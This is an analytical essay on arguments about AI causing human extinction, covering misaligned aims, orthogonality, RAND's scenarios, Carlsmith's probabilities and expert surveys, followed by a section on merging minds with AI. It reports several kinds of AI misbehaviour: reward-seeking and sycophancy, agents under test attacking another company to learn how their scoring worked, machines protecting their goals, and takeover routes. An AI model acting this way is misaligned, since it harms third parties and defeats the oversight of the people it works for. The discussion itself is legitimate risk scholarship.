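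Suppose a company trains a system on customers' ratings. The system might end up aiming to help customers, to please them or simply to get high ratings. As long as the only way to get a high rating is to be helpful, all three aims lead to the same behavior. They lead to different behavior once the system can manipulate customers or enter the ratings itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it gave us a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex rather than a single-minded desire for descendants. Those desires led to descendants in the conditions of the time, but once people had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. By analogy, a system may do what its trainers want until it has options it never had in training, and then pursue something they didn't foresee.

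Indifference would be enough for a superintelligence to kill us, provided that it had the power to rearrange the world. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's aphorism that an AI may neither love nor hate you, but that it can use your atoms for something else. If a superintelligence's aim were to have as much as possible of some strange thing, the arrangement of the world that suited it best would probably have no people in it.

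El Louadi objects that nobody has observed lethal misalignment, and that Yudkowsky and Soares present it as certain when it is at most possible. He argues that many current systems are sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when the users are wrong. He takes this to show excessive deference to people, the opposite of the cold pursuit of resources that the theory predicts. He also says that standard techniques have made catastrophic failures much rarer every year.

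The point about sycophancy seems to me to support Yudkowsky and Soares more than it undermines them. Developers wanted systems that give people good answers, but they rewarded answers that people liked and got systems that tell people what they like to hear. This is a small and harmless example of training that produces something its developers didn't want. El Louadi is right, though, that it isn't an example of a machine seeking power, which Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires.

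A different objection is that developers have advantages that natural selection lacked. They can test a system in thousands of situations, notice when it has picked up the wrong aim, and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that all of this testing happens before the system can overpower anyone, and that the outcome depends on how it behaves afterwards, which nobody can safely test. If it behaves badly then, there will be no second attempt. This is a good reason not to treat successful tests as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to expect failure, because lessons from small cases often apply to larger ones. How well they apply here depends partly on whether systems become powerful gradually, with time to learn from each step, or very suddenly.

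A superintelligence may also not be completely indifferent to us. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to exterminate anyone. States seek power but don't generally destroy all their competitors, perhaps partly because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. If a superintelligence cared about us even slightly, and had to give up little to spare us, it might do so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI whose concern for people was faint and distorted would be unlikely to want them to live as they would choose. An AI that liked the sound of human approval, for instance, could get more of it from a machine that produced the sound.

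That reply works for many possible distortions, but not all. Today's systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people value, so they could plausibly pick up some ordinary concern for people. The claim that training can't guarantee the intended aims is therefore much better supported than the claim that the aims it produces will almost certainly be lethal. The second premise of the extinction argument requires something like the latter claim.

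### Whether greater intelligence would bring better morals

Some people hope that a superintelligence would be more moral than we are because it would be much more rational. Chalmers associates this view in *The Singularity* with Kant, who thought that reason reveals what we ought to do and moves us to do it. Hume denied that beliefs alone can motivate anyone, so on his view a superintelligence could know everything about ethics without being motivated to act on it.

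Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require Hume to be right. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains as anyone would, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction. Similarly, a machine might lack the faculty needed to appreciate moral truths and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. Bostrom says this practical sort of intelligence is the kind that matters for predicting danger.

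Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the current argument for extinction relies on two different notions of intelligence. When people argue that a superintelligence would escape our control, they mean a machine with more of the general intelligence that humans have. When they argue that it could have any goal, they mean a machine with instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with far greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would be dangerous in the way the argument supposes.

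Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To be a threat to everyone, it would have to think beyond the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Defenders of the argument accept that it could have these thoughts. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them. They say it seems arbitrary to exclude thoughts just when they become ethical.

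The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could have all of these thoughts without acting on them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might wonder whether it would be better to protect ecosystems. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is the number of paperclips. Making paperclips is nearly always better by that standard, so the machine can reflect competently on its goal and still keep it.

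Häggström allows that a machine might change its goal in some cases. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser takes up ecosystem protection as its goal instead, and offer it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then agree, because that is how to get the most paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't just see that ecosystems are worth more and switch for that reason. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise them.

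This answer is consistent, but it makes the point true by definition. Nobody knows whether the systems people build will have a fixed final goal in Häggström's sense. They might be more like people, who have many conflicting aims, aren't sure which are fundamental, and sometimes change their minds after thinking it over. Häggström attributes this flexibility to confusion about what we want and suggests that a superintelligence would be free of it, but a system that learned from human writing might well be confused in the same way.

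Häggström's argument also assumes that a rational agent will protect its goals, which is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow largely accepts. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They argue that it requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that chooses actions by predicting how many paperclips will result would still decide against changing its goal, because it would predict fewer paperclips if it did.

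Müller and Cannon show that nobody can infer a fixed and alien goal from the definition of intelligence alone, but they have not shown that a superintelligence would be safe. An agent can understand an ethical argument and be unmoved by it, as many intelligent people are. Even a perfectly moral machine would not necessarily keep us alive. Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't endorse that conclusion. A machine that found those arguments convincing would be dangerous because of its morals.

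### What the systems of 2026 show about aims

Better evidence about current systems might not bring the two sides together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The sample included 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The opposing sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the finding fits the dispute over sycophancy, in which both sides accept that the systems flatter people but draw opposite conclusions.

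The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is nevertheless more relevant than any evidence available to El Louadi when he wrote in November 2025. The OpenAI agents involved were being tested for hacking ability, not serving the public. METR investigated their behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It found that their primary motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

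This fits part of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The agents pursued something nobody had asked them to, and harmed another company in the process, apparently without any hostility towards it. Information about the scoring is also a plausible instrumental goal, since it would help with almost any aim in the test. But METR's finding isn't evidence that the agents wanted to survive, to accumulate power in general or to harm people. METR also inferred the agents' motives from what they did and wrote, and a system's stated reasons may not be what drives its behaviour.

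Even if METR is right about the agents' motive, quite different aims could have produced it. The agents might have valued a high score for its own sake, in which case a far more capable successor could have a reason to take control of the scoring and keep people away from it. Or they might have been trying to do the assigned task well and misjudged what they were allowed to do, which better training and clearer limits might correct. We can't tell from the incident which aim they had, and a superintelligence built by other methods might have neither.

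Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, is more reassuring, rating the risk from misalignment as "low". This is some evidence against the idea that current training routinely produces systems intent on harming people, though it comes from the company that sells the model. The risk may be low because the model has good aims, or because it has too little ability or freedom to do much damage with bad ones. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, for example, would deserve a low rating for as long as it was weak and cooperation got it more digits. The rating would be reassuring about a superintelligence only if the model's aims were good and survived the training that made it superintelligent.

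## Whether it could kill everyone, and how likely people judge it

The third premise of the extinction argument is that a superintelligence whose aims conflicted with our survival would have the means to kill us. Whether this is true depends on what such a machine could do and on how hard the human species is to wipe out.

### Why extinction is harder than a catastrophe

More than eight billion people live in nearly every kind of environment on Earth, and some depend very little on the rest. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly all of them to cause extinction, and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

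Most outcomes that experts call catastrophic fall far short of killing everyone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than 100 billion dollars. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level by 2030 under business as usual. But a disaster that killed a million people would leave more than 99.98 per cent of humanity alive, so someone could consistently expect several such disasters and still think extinction almost impossible.

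Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out what has to happen between the two. An AI system does something dangerous, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. They count three outcomes as permanent disasters, namely extinction, a collapse that nobody can reverse, and permanent disempowerment, and they divide up the probability like this:

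P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent disaster without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that people would avoid all three outcomes even after a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers. For illustration, if the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, the first part comes to 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance of a permanent disaster without a catastrophe, the total is 5 per cent, and most of that risk involves no catastrophe.

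### RAND's three scenarios

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. He and two colleagues asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed, and then they tried to refute that hypothesis.

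They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly twelve thousand warheads. There are too few warheads to target everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A pandemic was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only four thousand, it would have to kill all but about one person in two million. Communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, so an AI would have to keep finding survivors long after the first outbreak. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not establish that this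 scenario is a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out either.

The other scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer thinks people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But far more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that may refute its hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. Anyone attempting it would have to hide a huge industrial effort from the rest of the world.

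The team thinks an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Sienicki and Sienicki are less strict because they also consider human misuse. A system with little autonomy could help a person who wanted to kill everyone, so the AI wouldn't need to have that objective itself.

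AI's need for human maintainers is probably our strongest protection at present. AI depends on power stations, data centres and chip factories that people run, and RAND expects this infrastructure to shut down if enough people die. An AI that understood this would have a reason to keep people alive, but only until robots could replace them, so this part of RAND's case may not last.

### Means nobody has listed and deaths nobody intends

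The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. RAND's team was in effect trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than itself. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an amateur chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win.

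The chess comparison gives us a reason to expect a superintelligence to beat us if winning is physically possible. Winning is always possible at the start of a chess game, but there may be no practical way to kill eight billion scattered people. One reader of the Observatory's reply complained that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the reply should have included a counterexample. But someone in 1900 listing every way to destroy a city would have left out nuclear weapons, so RAND's list may well be incomplete too.

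The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly one in 7,800. An AI that gained control by force, persuasion or payment could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The Dutch surrender shows that conquest can take far fewer deaths than extermination. But the occupation ended after five years because armies elsewhere kept fighting. The difficulty of reaching scattered survivors would still matter unless an AI took control almost everywhere and kept it. Perhaps a superintelligence could do that, but the Dutch example is little evidence that it could.

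RAND also concluded that none of its scenarios would plausibly end in extinction unless someone intended it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's institute and want to halt development, think extinction could also be a side effect of whatever goals AI systems pursued after disempowering humanity (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). People have driven many species extinct in much this way, by turning their habitats into farms and cities. We need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and tolerable temperatures, and machines that kept building factories and power stations could eventually deprive us of one of them.

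Being numerous and scattered helps people survive a temporary disaster, but it helps much less against an industrial expansion that continues for centuries and eventually reaches even remote places. The third premise is therefore fairly plausible for a superintelligence that already has secure control of the world and almost no concern for people. It is much less plausible for a system that still needs human maintainers and that other people or machines can oppose.

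### Losing control without an attack

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any machine seizing it. They say governments, economies and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

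If AI systems can do the same work as people better and more cheaply, each company or ministry that switches to them may be acting sensibly, and those that refuse may fall behind. But as institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. People whose work nobody needs also have less money and less political influence. These losses reinforce each other by making it harder for people to win a share of what the machines produce.

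Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of the danger, because a government that doesn't depend on taxes can more easily ignore its citizens. Such a government still needs soldiers who will obey it, but automation could remove that check too. This could happen without a hostile machine or a superintelligence, but only if people were unable to reverse the process. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to take them back, and that disempowerment is permanent only if they have no realistic way left to do so.

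Gradual disempowerment need not kill anyone, but people's survival would then depend on systems they could no longer influence. If machines could outbid people for land and energy, and no law protected a share for humans, many people could starve without anyone attacking them. For our species to die out, even subsistence farmers in places of little use to machines would have to starve in this way. So gradual disempowerment would leave us unable to prevent extinction, but something else would have to cause it.

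### Carlsmith's calculation

The best-known attempt to estimate the probabilities in the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith released in 2021. He divided the argument into six steps, covering the period up to 2070, and gave each step a probability that assumes all the earlier ones have come true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power: 65 per cent.
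2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 per cent.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40 per cent.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power and cause enormous damage, of the order of a trillion dollars: 65 per cent.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 per cent.
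6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. The first four steps alone come to about 14 per cent, so on Carlsmith's figures enormous damage is nearly three times as likely as the final catastrophe. The final figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Someone who accepted it, and thought that half of these catastrophes would kill everyone, should put extinction by this route at about 2.5 per cent.

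By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes are enough to produce such an increase, since adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps raises the product from 5 to 12 per cent.

One objection is that this method tends to produce low numbers, a problem Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any claim can be split into ten steps, and few people like to call a step certain. If they give each one 90 per cent, the product is only 35 per cent, even if the claim is nearly sure to be true. When judging later steps, people also struggle to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. By Carlsmith's fifth step, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which suggests that people are bad at controlling them and may well fail again. But so much damage would also be a very clear warning.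 The product also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse.

A single overall guess can also mislead, because a vivid story about machines taking over can seem more probable than it is if nobody counts the things that have to happen in it. The 5 per cent estimate has only six steps, and someone who thinks it is too low can say which of them Carlsmith has underestimated.

### Asking AI researchers

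Most of the quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of those who answered gave 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

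AI Impacts collected answers for the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. The mean answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was 18.3 per cent, raised by a minority of very high answers. The median was 10 per cent, twice that of the year before. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

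These estimates cover more than extinction, so a researcher who expected everyone to live comfortably under the permanent rule of machines could have answered 90 per cent. The people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task.

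If many sceptics decline for the same reason, the results overstate how worried researchers are. But the main question about extinction doesn't include that assumption, so Dietterich's complaint applies better to other parts of the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the surveys' leader says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. According to Portfolio, the sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

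The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about machines that could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. It is hard to see why doing every job would take machines 56 years longer than doing every task, and the organisers don't fully understand the gap either. Researchers whose views on timing depend so much on the question may not have a settled view on extinction.

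Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a different study, of more than four thousand AI researchers. Asked an open question about their concerns, only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent named misinformation. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' figures, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still name something more immediate when asked about AI in general.

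Opinion may also have shifted towards slower development since December 2024, when 34 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said a slower pace would make them most optimistic. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

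### The figures people give for themselves

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed, as a much wider public discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton gave his own view to the BBC that week, as International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. The non-profit Palisade Research then released interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises. People's estimates sound more comparable than they are:

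| Person | Estimate | What it is an estimate of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Scher and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within a decade | International Business Times Australia |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | Axios |
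| Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, with no period reported | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no period reported | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |

Bengio's and Amodei's figures are not estimates of extinction. Amodei has also given a range of 10 to 25 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which most people might survive. Williams's figure applies only if there is neither regulation nor a slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of that, it would contribute 35 percentage points to his overall estimate, and we would still need to know what he expected with regulation or a slowdown.

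The people in the table are also not a representative sample of AI researchers. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety researchers are overrepresented. The interviewees' employers might also gain from making AI sound powerful. Nanda still works for one of them, but he calls his own figure absurdly high and says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk.

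### What a probability means without frequencies

Axios compares these warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people find the figures alarming, but it could mislead them about where the figures come from. Airlines can estimate risk from millions of past flights, but there is no comparable record of how often civilisations that build a superintelligence die out.

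A probability of 10 per cent here is a degree of belief. Someone who holds it would be about as surprised by extinction as by drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. By 10 per cent he seems to mean that he is seriously concerned and very uncertain, and he might have said 5 or 20 for much the same reasons.

Such a figure still shows that the person neither expects extinction nor feels safe ignoring it. We can check it against their other beliefs, for example by using Carlsmith's six steps. Someone who accepts all of his probabilities but puts the overall risk by that route at 1 per cent has made a mistake somewhere. We can also measure how well people forecast events a few years ahead, though that skill may not carry over to an event without precedent.

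Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because people hear one another's numbers. In an extreme example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10 per cent in the title matches the human researchers' median answer in December 2024. Language models learn from text that discusses this risk, so their answers can hardly count as 241 independent opinions. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of researchers who work together and read the same surveys.

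Even a very uncertain estimate can matter to a decision. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Vermeer accepts that extinction is possible but opposes a halt, because people greatly value the benefits AI may bring and the danger is highly uncertain. Even if they agreed on the probability, they could still disagree about a halt, because they might differ on how much risk those benefits justify.

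## What it can mean to merge with a machine

Someone who doubts that people will stop building more powerful AI may hope that humans can merge with it instead. It is often unclear what merging would involve. Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine cover story, *The Merge*, describes the Merge as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. His main example is Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and has a brain implant that lets him move a cursor. In a 2017 blog post with the same title, Sam Altman wrote that merging could mean putting electrodes in our brains, or just becoming really close friends with a chatbot. Other people mean uploading, which is running one's mind on a computer. These possibilities are so different that an argument for one may not support the others.

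### Four relations between a person and a machine

The loosest relation between a human and a machine is tool use. Driving a car or asking a chatbot for a recipe lets a person do more, but it doesn't enlarge their mind.

A machine might instead become part of her mind, so that some of her remembering or reasoning happens in it. In this kind of merging, called extension, her brain could be intact and the machine could be outside her body, for example in her handbag.

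Replacement means that a machine takes over work that a person's brain used to do. It could replace a few damaged cells or, in principle, the whole brain.

In fusion, two subjects become one. A subject is anything that has experiences and its own point of view. A person is a subject and a dog probably is too, but a pocket calculator is not.

We can't tell from a device's location which relation a person has to it. A pacemaker is inside the body, but nobody thinks with it. We can't tell from the technique either. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) lists ways of enhancing a mind, including brain implants, devices outside the skull and uploading. It also describes an imaginary shop, the Center for Mind Design, that sells a bundle of enhancements called "Merge", which augments all of a customer's mental functions and gradually transfers them to the cloud over five years.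 The customer would presumably begin with extension and end with replacement. Despite the name, she might never go through fusion, because the process need not involve anyone else for her to fuse with.

### Why fusion needs a second subject

Derek Parfit's paper "Personal Identity" (1971) describes fusion, in which two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. If one of them liked Giotto and the other liked Palladio, the new person can like both. If one always voted Labour and the other always voted Conservative, the new person will be a floating voter. Whether either original person survives is a further question, but fusion clearly starts with two people.

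If an AI system has no experiences, connecting a brain to it, however closely, cannot join two subjects into one, because there is only one subject. The person has gained a part, perhaps a very large and capable one, and "merging with AI" is an inflated name for extension or replacement. She could still change a great deal. If the system had aims, in the sense that it reliably steered towards certain outcomes, it might pull her decisions towards those outcomes even though it was not a second subject.

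Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system is a subject. Kammerer (2020), in *Self-building technologies*, offers three conditions for being a self, by which he means roughly a person. A self needs some coherence among its beliefs, emotions and reactions. It needs to represent itself fairly accurately, and more directly than it represents others. It also needs some control over its behaviour and thinking. Kammerer doesn't claim these conditions are enough, so a chatbot that met all three might still not be a self.

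His conditions are more useful for judging what an attempted fusion would produce. He says that a creature with wildly incoherent beliefs and reactions might host two or more selves. If a surgeon connected a person to an AI subject that wanted quite different things, the result would probably be two selves that communicate very well. For one self to emerge, their beliefs and aims would have to converge, as the two voters' did in Parfit's example.

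A machine can also make someone more of a single self without itself being a subject. Kammerer imagines Emma, who loves her husband but resents him whenever she sees a more attractive man. She buys an app for her augmented reality glasses that makes attractive strangers look slightly plainer, and the resentment goes away. He argues that she becomes more coherent and more in control, and so more fully a self. The app only filters what she sees, so nobody would say that she had fused with it.

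The closest real case to fusion involves two people and no machine. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay sensory signals to the rest of the brain. Their family and doctors have reported that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. In *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011, Susan Dominus described Krista, who loved ketchup, eating it while Tatiana, who disliked it, tried to scrape it off her own tongue.

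Most of this evidence comes from people who know the twins rather than from controlled experiments. But if it is roughly right, two brains can share sensations through living tissue and still belong to two people. The ketchup story makes sense only if there are two people, one who likes the taste and one who doesn't. Fusion may still be possible. The two halves of an ordinary brain communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres, and we usually count the result as one person. Perhaps a thick enough connection of the right kind would turn two subjects into one, but nobody knows how thick it would need to be or what kind would work.

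### The extended mind

People may be able to extend their minds with machines even if they can't yet fuse with them. In *The extended mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued that things much simpler than computers already extend our minds. The paper lists Clark first because he believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often press it just to see whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with an implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of her thinking. But the button does the same job for an ordinary player, and the only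 obvious difference is that it does so outside the skull.

Under their general rule, now known as the parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking if it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers apply similar reasoning to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a twin of Otto's who is physically identical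 from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men seem to have different beliefs even though their bodies are the same inside.

This would be absurd if every object that someone consulted became part of her mind, so it matters what is special about Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers mention four features:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
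2. He can get the information from it without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They think the first three are crucial but are unsure about the fourth, since people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

Clark and Chalmers answer most of the objections based on differences between Otto and Inga. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's memory, and she can't use it while she is asleep. Otto has to read the address, whereas Inga just remembers it. But in the *Terminator* films, the machine's memories appear as text across its field of vision, and they still seem to be its memories.

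Nothing in the argument suggests that people could move their experiences into a machine by relying on it more. Clark and Chalmers do think that the self extends, and they say that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. But they allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside a person, so Otto's memory could extend into his notebook while his consciousness stayed in his head.

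### Whether being connected is enough

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that something is part of a mind because it is closely connected to one. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician was using it. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it.

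Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what goes on inside it. It has to involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The marks in Otto's notebook mean 53rd Street only because people agreed to use such marks that way, but nobody had to agree on what Inga's brain cells mean. They also think brains process information in distinctive ways, which psychologists describe in laws of memory and perception, and that notebooks and gadgets don't follow these laws.

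In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Andy Clark objects that the question about the pencil is badly chosen, because a single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet neurons are parts of minds. He also points out that people can solve problems by picturing overlapping circles, whose meaning is a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention settles what circles on paper mean, but a mental picture of them could get its meaning another way.

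Critics are right that connection alone isn't enough, but Clark and Chalmers don't rely on connection alone. They count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it guides his actions as a memory would, which a rock he always carried would not do. It is harder to say how similar the notebook's role has to be to that of memory. The notebook and Inga's memory look alike if we consider only how Otto and Inga reached the museum, but much less alike if we also consider how each person forgets things or is reminded of something by a smell.

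Technology has weakened one of Adams and Aizawa's arguments. They argued that brains process information differently from devices such as phones, digital cameras and personal computers, because brains could handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions and the devices could not. Phones can now do both. Adams and Aizawa could reply that phones do these things in a different way from brains, but they would need different evidence to show it.

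The two sides partly agree about whether people could merge with machines. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind, but she notes that Adams and Aizawa accept it as a logical possibility and deny only that it happens in our world. They could therefore accept that a future device was part of someone's mind if the right sort of processing went on in it, but not that someone could make a device part of her mind just by using it a lot.

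### Six test cases

The following cases are different enough to show what a claim about merging does and doesn't cover.

1. The assistant: a woman consults an AI system on her phone all day and rarely decides anything without it.
2. The cursor implant: a device in her brain detects the movements she intends to make and moves a cursor accordingly.
3. The memory chip: a chip takes over from her hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories of events.
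4. Gradual replacement: tiny artificial devices replace her neurons one at a time, each doing what the old neuron did, until no neurons are left.
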